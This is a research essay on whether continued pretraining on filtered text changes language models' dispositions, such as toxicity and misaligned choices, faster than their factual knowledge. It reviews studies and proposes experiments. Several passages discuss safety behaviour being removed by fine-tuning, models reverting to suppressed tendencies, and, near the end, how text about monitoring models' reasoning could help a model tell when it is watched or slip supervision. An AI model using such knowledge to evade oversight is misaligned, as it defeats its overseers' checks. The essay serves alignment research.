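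Their explanation closely resembles the gradient argument. Whatever the new examples have in common quickly shifts all the old representations in the same direction. Here that shift favours the new answers and suppresses the old ones. The changes specific to individual facts build up slowly and cause the lasting damage. Subtracting a single dominant direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while subtracting a random direction had no effect.

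With facts about real products, recall did not recover during training, but the same subtraction restored most of it. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and they expect natural recovery to be weaker on real data. Still, a sharp fall in factual accuracy early in continued pretraining shouldn't count as evidence that the facts are gone, because it may come from the same kind of shared shift that changes style. The slower change is in what the model has stored, which a single accuracy score doesn't measure.

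### Does the account carry over to filtering?

The largest difference is that training on PubMed adds a domain, whereas filtering removes a little from a broad mixture. A million abstracts all push the model towards one subject and one kind of prose. If a base model would open a document like a biomedical abstract 1% of the time (an invented figure), each abstract pushes it by 0.99. In the toxicity example, each clean document pushed by 0.02, about fifty times less, and the push shrank as training went on. The figure of 1,000 to 10,000 documents is therefore weak evidence of how long a filtered continuation would need. The GPT-2 experiments, which used the cleanest 2% of the web for training, are closer to the PubMed case than to filtering.

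Zhang and Wu also measured mostly how fast a model learns new facts, and slow learning doesn't guarantee slow forgetting. Their C4 results are more relevant because they track knowledge the model already had. But the abstracts did not systematically omit particular facts found in C4, and the longest run was far shorter than a full midtraining stage.

The topics a model tends to write about are a disposition, even though they look like content. Topic shifted as readily as style did, so a model could become less likely to bring up a subject without losing any knowledge of it. Suppose a filter removes virology. The remaining documents all have openings, but none of those openings is about viruses, so by the arithmetic above the model will start fewer documents on viruses. Someone who let it write freely and counted the virological details would record a loss of knowledge. But the model might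 still answer a direct question about a virus as well as before, because the question supplies the topic.

### How much of alignment is superficial?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Their main evidence was that 1,000 well-chosen examples could turn a base model into a capable assistant. This work is about post-training, so it bears on continued pretraining only by analogy.

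The hypothesis fits the evidence on toxicity well. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the last layer of LLaMA 2 base models to imitate the output of the chat versions. That layer turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The 7B model's toxicity score fell from 0.77 to zero, the same as the chat model's. Its accuracy on school maths rose from 4% to 14%, but the chat model reached 23%. Across both model sizes, the new layer reproduced on average 58% of the chat models' gain in maths and 78% of their gain in truthfulness.

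In one maths problem, the altered model set out a bakery bill step by step, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten tokens of a response, where the new layer removed nearly all of the difference. That matches what Zhang and Wu saw with abstracts.

However, a model can become more polished without becoming more civil. Chen, Perin and colleagues tested the 7B model trained on 1,000 examples using Zhou and colleagues' approach, and its toxicity score was 0.86, worse than the base model's.

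Other researchers disagree about where in a model the changes happen. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the final layers change most, as a surface view would predict. But training only the last fifth of the layers worked badly. It gave OLMo 2 1B a score of 13.5% on school maths, compared with 19% from training all the layers. In larger models, training the middle layers gave the best results. The altered last layer in the other study also fell short on maths, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

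Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, agrees that post-training mainly changes how a model uses what it already represents, but argues that this change isn't confined to layers near the output. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of both base and post-trained models could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed this by changing weights in the middle layers. When models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average. In the two models that Laubrock could follow stage by stage, that change came from the early layers. Behaviour can therefore change through layers far from the output while the underlying information stays intact.

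Researchers also disagree about whether skills are superficial in the same sense as style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note that critics have taken continued gains from more post-training as evidence against the hypothesis. They propose instead measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. They studied maths, translation and instruction following, and found that programs as short as 151 kilobytes produced strong performance on some of these tasks.

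That weakens the inference from Zhang and Wu's low-rank results that whatever needs only a small change is mere style. In LLaMA 2 7B, 0.04% of the weights is about 2.7 million numbers, or some 5 megabytes at 16 bits each. If a far smaller change can bring out a skill, small changes aren't limited to style. The more useful contrast may be between bringing out what a model already has and storing something new. LLaMA 2 had surely been trained on academic prose before it was trained on the abstracts, while many of the medical findings in them would have been new to it. Making a model lose a stored fact is a different task from either, and none of these studies measured how large a change that would take.

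## Does the difference survive when both are measured in the same way?

Most of the experiments so far measured dispositions by default behaviour and knowledge by elicited behaviour. Toxicity counts as reduced if insults appear less often, but a fact counts as retained if the model states it when asked directly, even if the model would never have mentioned it otherwise. The apparent difference between dispositions and facts could therefore come from using two kinds of test.

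Some invented figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose a filtered continuation closed the following shares of the gap:

| | Default behaviour | Elicited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | 60% | 15% |
| Factual knowledge | 50% | 5% |

Within each column, the difference between the disposition and knowledge is only 10 points. Comparing the default score for the disposition with the elicited score for knowledge gives a difference of 55 points, but 45 of those come from the choice of test.

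### Where the evidence falls

The next table places the real evidence in the same four cells, counting only continued pretraining.

| | Default behaviour | Elicited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Toxicity without a prompt, and choices in scenarios about AI. Large changes, after training on selected or added text. | Toxicity after toxic prompts. Smaller changes. |
| Factual knowledge | Subjects that a model tends to write about. Quick changes, after training on a single field. | Direct questions about facts that the new text left out. Little or no change. |

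Two of the cells contain little evidence. For elicited dispositions, the main evidence is that Gehman and colleagues' cleaned GPT-2 improved less when the prompt was toxic. None of the toxicity experiments described so far retrained a cleaned model on rude text to test whether it picked up rudeness faster than a model that had never read any. For default knowledge, the only evidence is Zhang and Wu's finding that a model's choice of topic shifts quickly. None of the studies let a model write freely and counted the withheld facts it mentioned.

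The missing evidence matters more for dispositions than for facts. A harder test can show that a model still has something it seemed to have lost, but it can't show that a model lacks something it has just displayed. After training on 60 billion tokens of Persian, Oji and colleagues' model still named the right city when asked a plain question in English, which was enough to show that it had kept the fact. When a model stops producing insults, a plain test doesn't show whether it has lost the tendency or only stopped displaying it.

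### Old tendencies beneath new behaviour

The best evidence on this question comes from kinds of training other than continued pretraining. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a GPT-2 model before and after preference training, which trains a model to favour one of two continuations over the other. They built 24,576 pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of a Wikipedia sentence. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

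Each layer of this model contains 4,096 units. A unit responds to a pattern in the model's internal state and then adds something to that state, which makes some words more likely. Lee and colleagues found units that promote swear words and insults. Preference training left these units almost unchanged, but many tiny changes elsewhere shifted the internal state so that it activated them less often. When the researchers made just seven of the units respond more strongly, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before preference training. Perplexity hardly changed, so the model had not simply broken down.

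This shows that a large fall in toxicity can leave the means of producing toxic text intact, but it doesn't show that continued pretraining works the same way. Unlike ordinary next-token training, this kind of preference training discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Lee and colleagues suspect that this constraint is why the changes were so small and widespread.

More recent work on post-training suggests the same. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* removed LLaMA 2's measured toxicity by changing only its last layer. It also tested chat models that had lost their safety training through slight further tuning. Chen and colleagues report that attaching the separately trained layer restored 88% of the lost effect without lowering accuracy on MMLU. A model's safety behaviour can therefore disappear and return while its measured knowledge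 stays the same. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that directions corresponding to traits, extracted from early pretraining checkpoints, could still steer the finished assistant. The suppression of traits happened mostly during preference training.

### Stories without twists

The experiment closest to filtered continuation used children's stories. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write short stories with features such as foreshadowing, an unhappy ending or a plot twist. They then trained the models further to stop writing twists, using either filtering alone or filtering combined with one of two other techniques, randomisation and "mix and match".

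To test whether the twists were really gone, the researchers trained the models to write them again. The comparison model had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of stories that a classifier judged to have a twist, at the higher of the two learning rates.

| Earlier training | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
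| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix and match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left twists in 44% of stories, so it only partly changed the model's default behaviour. Adding randomisation lowered the rate to 12%, the same default rate as in the comparison model, which had never seen a twist. But after 30 steps of retraining, the model trained with filtering and randomisation wrote twists in 56% of its stories, compared with 31% for the comparison model.

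Almost every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, so the samples may have been as small as 16 stories. A difference of 25 points between two samples that small could easily be chance. The overall pattern is more reliable. Across both learning rates, all six models that had lost their twists were ahead of the comparison model after 30 steps, with results between 44% and 88%. Simple classifiers could also still detect twists from the models' internal states.

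Jain and colleagues call the change a "wrapper", a thin adjustment on top of an ability that is still there. They found the same thing when they taught a model to count one letter in a string and then trained it to count another. In some runs the model seemed to lose the first skill, but disabling between 5 and 15 of its internal units restored it. Whether to include a twist is closer to a disposition, and counting is closer to procedural knowledge, but both had persisted when the researchers tested them by trying to bring them back.

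### Reverting towards pretraining

If the old tendency is still in the model, later training might bring it back by accident. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example texts or answers. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions.

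The models trained on more positive examples started out more positive, but a small number of negative examples made them drop faster and end up lower than the others. A higher starting point alone would explain the longer fall, but not the lower endpoint. The decline slowed after the rapid drop. Ji and colleagues interpret the drop as a rebound towards the behaviour learned in pretraining, and the slowdown as resistance to moving away from it. Diminishing returns could also explain part of the slowdown.

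Their theory compares the training datasets to springs joined end to end. When a little new data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

change in fit ∝ 1 ÷ size of the dataset.

The theory predicts that if a model trained on 550 billion tokens and then on a billion very different ones, a small later disturbance would affect what it learned from the last billion about 550 times as much as what it learned from the first 550 billion. But the theory assumes that the two datasets are distinct, and filtered text is mostly the same kind of text as the original pretraining data. The theory also doesn't distinguish dispositions from facts, so a tone or a fact should be hard to dislodge if the model learned it from a lot of text.

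None of these studies of persistence used continued pretraining on an ordinary web corpus. Lee and colleagues used preference training, and Ji and colleagues used example answers and reviews. Jain and colleagues continued training on filtered text, but they used small models, simple stories and a reduced learning rate.

### A tendency that stayed changed

Tice and colleagues looked for the same kind of reversion by training their finished assistants further on multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, to see whether tendencies that post-training had only suppressed would return. The misalignment rates barely changed, and the team concludes that its method robustly changes models' final tendencies.

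The changed disposition survived further training on multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, which is good evidence that further training does not always undo such a change. Harmless training can be a serious test, since training on Wikipedia was enough to bring back suppressed biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' study. But multiple-choice questions and Python exercises do little to prompt a model to behave like a misaligned AI, whereas Ji and colleagues trained their models on text that directly opposed the earlier training. The two results are compatible if a changed disposition survives unrelated training but is quickly reversed by opposing training.

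Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmful advice supports this. Their four main assistants differed clearly under ordinary prompts before the fine-tuning. Afterwards, no pretraining mix gave consistently better results than the others, even if it had been filtered from the start or had included aligned documents throughout.

If elicitation removes the difference between the unfiltered model and the one filtered from the start, there is no gap left, so we can't measure what share of it continued pretraining closes. The gap in factual knowledge is much more durable. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on text from the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models remained substantially resistant to relearning it. They report that post-training safeguards in earlier work usually failed within a few hundred steps.

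In models filtered from the start, filtering held up better under elicitation for knowledge than for dispositions, which is the opposite of the pattern claimed for continued pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from another project that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that this filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to further training.

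### Can a disposition be elicited at all?

Dispositions and factual knowledge may need different measures. A model that writes a rude reply when prompted for one shows knowledge of how rude people write, but it need not be disposed to rudeness, just as a novelist can write a convincing bully without being one. By this reasoning, default behaviour is the right measure of a disposition, and the persistence studies have found only that models retain knowledge of what toxic text looks like.

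*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents, so that the persona and the situation together predict what the speaker does. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends without changing persona. A model's disposition therefore includes how it responds in unusual or provocative situations as well as ordinary ones, as long as the prompt doesn't simply tell it how to behave. Toxic prompts are a fair test of disposition because people do write rude things to models, whereas an instruction to play a villain mostly tests knowledge.

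If default behaviour is the only measure of a disposition, the claim that dispositions change more readily than knowledge is removed becomes true partly by definition. The content a model produces by default also shifts easily, as the results on topics show.

A fairer test compares the training needed to restore what continued pretraining appeared to remove with the training needed to teach the same thing to a model trained on filtered text from the start. Jain and colleagues did this for twists, and the same method works for facts. If the first model relearns 50 missing dates in a tenth of the steps the second needs, it had probably kept most of them in some form. This test puts dispositions and facts on a comparable scale and distinguishes restoring an old tendency from teaching a new one. The harmful-advice experiment can't make that distinction because its results cover only the models'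 final behavior, not how quickly they reached it.

### Other differences between the experiments

Even with matched tests, the experiments on dispositions and facts would differ in several ways, probably most of all in the amount of relevant text. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 aligned documents for each scenario in one of their question sets. Their continued pretraining used about an eleventh of the aligned text, or about 250 documents per scenario if they sampled evenly. The Persian text in Oji and colleagues' experiment contained no sentences about the chosen subjects. Given this difference, we should expect the first experiment to have changed the model more than the second.

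The learning rate also affects the results. Jain and colleagues used a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. With filtering alone, twists remained in 44% of stories at the higher rate and apparently 69% at the lower one. The higher rate also removed more of the information about twists from the models' internal states. Continued pretraining at close to the original rate might therefore change a model more deeply than most of the persistence studies suggest. That would apply to facts too, so a comparison between dispositions and facts needs to use the same rate for both.

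Model size could exaggerate the difference. Much of the evidence that toxicity falls easily comes from GPT-2, while the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from models with about 7 billion weights. Wang and colleagues found that toxicity fell less in larger models. Ji and colleagues found that the rebound grew stronger as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and as pretraining grew from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. Comparing toxicity in a small model with facts in a large one would therefore make dispositions look easier to change than they are.

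Finally, a model learns its tone from an enormous number of examples and most individual facts from very few. It is hard to say whether this makes tone harder or easier to change than facts. Under Ji and colleagues' theory, a tendency learned from more text should resist change better, so a quick fall in toxicity would be more impressive. But under the gradient argument, tone should change more easily, because almost every new document also bears on it.

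The tests also average over these examples differently. A toxicity score measures one tendency over thousands of prompts, so even a small general shift shows up. A knowledge test usually has only one or a few questions about each fact, and its score is an average over many facts. If a model lost every rarely mentioned fact but kept the famous ones, that average might barely change.

An experiment with an invented character could compare a tendency and a fact that have equal support. Suppose 300 pretraining documents show an innkeeper called Marta Veld always being rude to her guests, and also mention that her inn is in Leeds. The text used for continued pretraining then leaves her out. Afterwards, researchers have the model continue a scene in which a guest greets her, and separately ask it where her inn is. The rudeness and the location would have appeared equally often in training, and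 last appeared at the same point. If they faded at the same rate, the difference in the earlier experiments would probably come from how much text supports a disposition or a fact, and how often the new text bears on it.

### Measuring both in one run

The most direct evidence would come from a single run of continued pretraining on text filtered to remove both toxic material and a body of facts, followed by tests of the model's toxicity and its knowledge of those facts, each by default and under elicitation. One brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does this, even with only one test each for toxicity and knowledge, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

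The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues' continued pretraining on aligned documents and from the two toxicity studies that also reported MMLU scores. None of these studies tried to remove the knowledge they tested, so they can't show whether a withheld fact is harder to remove than a tendency.

Jain and colleagues' story experiment has the most useful design, because it measured behaviour before and after an attempt to restore it and included a comparison model that was never trained on the feature. To compare dispositions with knowledge, it would need a second target, such as a fact about a recurring character, removed from the same stories. The claim has reasonable support when dispositions are measured by default behaviour and knowledge by direct questions. It is unknown whether any difference remains when both are measured in the same way, but the little evidence on elicited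 dispositions suggests that it would be smaller.

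## What can continued training show about filtering for values, and about filtering for capabilities?

Continuing to train an existing model on filtered text costs little enough that a developer who is unsure whether to filter the next model's data from the start could try this first and see what changes. How much the developer learns from this trial depends on whether the filter is meant to keep out a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous biology, or to shape values, such as how an assistant acts when nobody checks its work.

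O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering from the start of pretraining durably prevents precise knowledge but does not durably prevent tendencies such as toxicity. The claim about continued pretraining on filtered text is the reverse, that tendencies change and knowledge stays.

### The hypothesis and its evidence

O'Brien and colleagues tried to reconcile their results with two other studies from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. By O'Brien and colleagues' account, both groups found that their filtered models, after safety training, sometimes gave in more easily than unfiltered ones to prompts designed to get harmful answers. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models knew less about their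 subject and were harder to corrupt.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore restrict that explanation to what they call propensities, such as toxicity, attempts to comply with harmful requests, and keeping to a particular set of principles. A model can show any of these without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of the documents.

To test this, they took two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Their attacks included fine-tuning the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers and putting examples of such answers into the prompt. They gave the models 250 new harmful requests and had GPT-4o grade the replies. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to the fine-tuning attack, and it was substantially more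 vulnerable to the examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking, applied after training, protected both models.

This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large models behave the same way. The grader also scored how correct and specific each answer was, so the test measured some knowledge as well as willingness.

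Small size probably doesn't explain the result, though. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models about as large, and the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering was also ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The filtered models generalised better than an unfiltered one when trained to refuse medical questions, whereas in earlier work on toxicity, less exposure to toxic text made correct refusals harder to train. Both findings fit the hypothesis.

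The part about a small subset of documents is less convincing, because toxic text also makes up only about 2% of the documents in Gehman and colleagues' web corpus. A better explanation may be that a model can piece together some behaviours from the text that remains after filtering. For example, a model trained on ordinary quarrels can produce an insult that was not in its training text, but it cannot work out from those quarrels what year a particular bridge opened.

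The word "durably" also needs qualifying. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, trained on data from which viral proteins had been removed. Filtering generally hurt the larger models more, which is desirable in a safeguard. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every size, and the most expensive case cost $47 to $79. The paper estimates that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming suitable text is available.

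O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still substantially resistant after a fine-tuning run of that length, so $100 may recover only part of the missing knowledge. They agree that the computing is cheap, but expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle. The public benchmark they used, with its accompanying documents, cost its makers over $200,000. Filtering from the start is therefore more durable than safeguards added after training, but mainly against people who don't have the filtered text.

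### Why the pattern reverses

Part of the reversal comes from comparing different tests. Filtering from the start changed dispositions under ordinary prompts in Longpre and colleagues' models and in Tice and colleagues' base model. In the experiment on Maini and colleagues' models, filtering failed to protect the models under attack. Continued pretraining has also changed dispositions under ordinary prompts, and there is little reason to expect those changes to survive an attack any better. Filtering from the start and continued pretraining on filtered text may therefore have much the same effect on dispositions.

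Filtering can keep a model from learning a fact, but it rarely makes a model forget one it has already learned. So if a model still knows a fact after continued training on filtered text, that doesn't show whether a model trained only on filtered text would have learned it.

Continuation measures how easily a model loses something when the text about it stops, while filtering from the start measures how easily the model learns it without that text. Both losing and learning can be hard for a precise fact but may be fairly easy for a general tendency, at least under ordinary prompts. Continuation would then predict the effects of filtering from the start better for values than for capabilities. But this assumes that removing text is enough to shift a tendency, and the continuations that clearly shifted one used selected or specially written text.

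### What a capability trial can tell a developer

If a model's knowledge is unchanged after a filtered continuation, a developer has learned very little about filtering from the start. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that filtering from the start would keep out some body of knowledge. If it would, a short continuation still has a 90% chance of leaving the score unchanged, because the model learned the facts long ago. If it would not, the chance is 95%. (All three figures are invented.) After seeing an unchanged score, her estimate should be

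0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%.

A one-point change in score after continued pretraining on filtered text doesn't show that the filter is ineffective. Filtering from the start of pretraining can have a much larger effect, and it brought O'Brien and colleagues' models down to chance on the completion questions.

Continued training can also hide the damage done by an overly broad filter. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 44.9% to 43.2%, while a milder one left it at 44.8%. A model that had already learned ordinary biology would probably keep it through a short continuation, so a developer could easily miss the damage.

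A trial is more useful if it tests facts the checkpoint has not learned, such as events after its training data ends or subjects so obscure that it still scores at chance on them. For such facts, continued pretraining on filtered text resembles filtering from the start on a small scale. Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment worked this way for facts that their model could not yet recall in Persian. A developer could use the same approach to measure how much her filter lets through.

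For other facts, training a small model from scratch may be a better use of the same money. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per weight, a model with 521 million weights needs

6 × 521 million × 10.4 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10^19

operations. Continuing a 6.9B model for a billion tokens takes about 4.1 × 10^19. Rathi and Radford trained models of this smaller size to compare filters, and could see clear differences in how well the models predicted medical text. They needed 1.8 billion weights before question benchmarks gave any useful signal.

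Small models understate the effect of filtering, but in a fairly predictable way. Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of that model's computation if they had removed whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 if they had removed individual tokens. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

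### What a value trial can tell a developer

A changed disposition is easier to detect than lost knowledge, but harder to attribute to the filter. The continued training comes last, which may exaggerate its effect, but comparing the model with a control that continued training on unfiltered text removes much of this problem.

Even then, the text that replaces the removed documents may be responsible for the change. A developer who replaces rude documents with encyclopaedia articles, for example, has also added a polite source. Tice and colleagues avoided this by resampling from the documents that passed the filter.

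Post-training is the bigger risk to a prediction about values. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues' filtered model scored 14 points better than the unfiltered one on the article questions and 18 points better on the textbook questions. The table shows how many points of each difference remained afterwards.

| System prompt | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 4.6 |
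| Describes the model as an AI assistant | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Adds that it is helpful | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Adds that it is helpful, honest and harmless | 5.8 | 8.2 |

Without a system prompt, the remaining difference on the article questions is only about twice its standard error across prompt wordings. A developer might reproduce the whole effect of filtering on the base model through continued pretraining and still learn little about the finished assistant.

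Differences in knowledge seem to survive later training better. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model and one of their filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, to check that the filtered model wasn't scoring lower merely because it was unfamiliar with the format. On the harder biology questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the difference stayed just under ten points. This was a much milder test than full post-training. It used about 36 million tokens instead of several billion, and the team had filtered the documents to keep them from teaching the missing biology.

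### A study that could separate the explanations

The expensive models that such a study needs already exist. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues each released a 6.9B model trained on unfiltered text and another trained on filtered text from the start. O'Brien and colleagues filtered for biology, and Tice and colleagues filtered for text about AI. Both unfiltered models come from the same checkpoint, but the teams then used different midtraining mixtures. To allow a comparison with both filtered models, continued training therefore has to start from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model for biology and from Tice and colleagues' for alignment.

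The researchers would run two continuations from each starting point, one without documents about hazardous biology or about AI, and a control that includes them. Everything else should match, including the order of the shared documents and the learning rate. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate to three quarters of its pretraining peak at the start of their continuations, which might change a finished model regardless of the text it trains on.

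A further run would keep the unfiltered text and add documents about AI systems behaving well, to measure how much the added text can change the model in the same number of tokens. Tice and colleagues' run of this kind lasted a billion tokens, so a longer study would need a longer run.

Training on ten billion tokens instead of one billion would give filtering more opportunity to have an effect. At the rates given earlier, each run would cost about $500 to $650. Three repeats of the filtered run and the control, from both starting points, would make twelve runs and cost roughly $6,000 to $7,800, less than a quarter of the cost of training one new model from scratch. Repeats would show how much the results vary by chance, which neither team could afford to measure for whole pretraining runs. The models filtered from the start would still be single runs, so some uncertainty would remain in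 the gap itself.

The researchers would test each model for misaligned choices and for knowledge of hazardous biology before continued pretraining, after it, and after post-training. Every model should have the same post-training, including those trained on filtered data from the start. The post-training data also needs filtering for biology, because some of the roughly 104,000 science conversations in Tice and colleagues' mixture might teach a filtered model what it had missed.

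### Working out the shares

Suppose the control ends with the published scores of the unfiltered models, 36.34% on the biology completion questions and 45% misaligned choices on the article questions. Suppose the filtered continuation ends at 35.1% and 36%. These last two scores are invented. The models filtered from the start scored 24.44% and 31%, so the shares of the gap closed are

knowledge: (36.34 − 35.1) ÷ (36.34 − 24.44) = 1.24 ÷ 11.90 ≈ 10%

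disposition: (45 − 36) ÷ (45 − 31) = 9 ÷ 14 ≈ 64%.

This looks like strong support for the claim that dispositions change more readily. But there are only 1,076 completion questions, and the standard error of a score of 36.34% is

√(0.3634 × 0.6366 ÷ 1,076) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 points. The change of 1.24 points is smaller than the error in either score. If we treat the two scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Two standard errors either way would put the share for knowledge anywhere between −24% and 45%.

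The two models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question gives a more precise test. A drop of 1.24 points is a net loss of 13 correct answers. If the filtered continuation missed 57 questions that the control got right, and got right 44 that the control missed, the standard error of the net loss would be about √101, or 10 questions. Even then, chance could easily produce a drop of this size.

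The disposition result is firmer but not precise. If both scores have a standard error of two points, as the score of Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model does, the share of 64% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The 54-point difference between the two shares would then have a standard error of about 27 points, which puts it only two standard errors from zero. This doesn't count any uncertainty in the models filtered from the start.

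Without the question-by-question comparison, detecting a drop of 1.24 points at two standard errors would take about 12,000 completion questions. Writing that many good questions is a lot of work. An easier option is to record how much more probability the model assigns to the right answer than to the most likely wrong answer, because this margin can shrink long before the model changes its answer.

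### Reading the possible results

The table covers the main combinations. It assumes the researchers have measured both shares well enough to tell them apart. "Changed" means the filtered continuation ended closer to the model filtered from the start than its control did.

| Misaligned choices | Biology knowledge | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Removing text for this long shifts the tendency sooner than the knowledge. The claim holds for ordinary prompts. |
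| Changed | Changed by a similar share | The claim fails for these two targets, unless the continuation damaged the model in general. |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | A continuation of this length is a poor substitute for filtering from the start on both targets. |
| Unchanged | Changed | The claim has the order backwards for these targets. |

If misaligned choices change only in the run with added documents, the developer should credit the added examples and not the filter.

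Filtering from the start of pretraining has already changed scores for both the tendency and biology knowledge. If continued pretraining on filtered text left either score unchanged, that would be evidence against using continued pretraining to test filtering, but not against filtering itself. Continued pretraining takes less compute, and the researchers can check it against these known results before anyone relies on it for a new target.

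As in the midtraining test proposed earlier, the model would count as having lost biology knowledge only if its score fell below the starting model's.

For a developer, the value of continuation as a test of filtering depends on scores after post-training. If the filtered continuation keeps its advantage over the control, and the model filtered from the start keeps a similar one, continuation has predicted something of practical value. If only the model filtered from the start keeps its advantage, early filtering had a lasting effect that continuation could not reproduce. If both advantages disappear, continuation would have accurately predicted an effect that does not last through post-training.

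### Targets that combine knowledge and values

Biology questions and misaligned choices are convenient to compare because they mostly measure different things, but some text that developers might want to remove contains both facts and material that could shape a model's dispositions. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. These discussions contain facts about methods, such as what a monitor looks for, and may also contain examples of AI systems accepting supervision or trying to escape it.

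If the hypothesis is right, filtering from the start of pretraining should work fairly well on the facts, which are precise and appear in few documents. Its effect on the tendency is harder to predict, because the same filter would remove examples of AI systems behaving well under supervision, and Tice and colleagues' filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on darker personality traits. If the filter were applied only during continued pretraining, the model would probably keep the facts, whatever happened to its behaviour.

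A single test of behaviour could therefore mislead for both kinds of model. A trainee cashier who doesn't know about the camera above the till can't plan around it, but that doesn't make her honest. Similarly, a model trained on filtered text from the start might leave a monitor alone only because it has no knowledge of monitors. A model filtered through continued pretraining might do so because the subject no longer comes up unprompted, although it could still describe the monitor in detail if asked.

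Researchers could separate these cases by asking each model direct questions about monitoring, then giving it the same scenario twice, once with no explanation of the monitor and once with a full one. If a model chooses well only without the explanation, its good behaviour depended on ignorance. A model that chooses well both times probably has a better underlying tendency. The version with the explanation also matters in practice because a deployed model may read about monitoring on a web page or in a company's documentation. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, and a model filtered for facts about monitoring could presumably use those facts just as easily if they were in its prompt.

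For such text, Tice and colleagues suggest adding positive examples, putting existing discussions of misalignment in a new context, and filtering selectively. Token-level filtering might help with the selective filtering. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. One lets the model read the unwanted tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, and the other also replaces them with a placeholder. With the placeholder, a developer could keep the story of an AI system that accepts supervision and hide the details of how the supervision works. They tested this only on medical text, where a classifier can pick out the words for diseases and drugs. The unwanted tokens could be much harder to separate in an account of monitoring, because the same sentence may describe both the method and the AI system's response to it.
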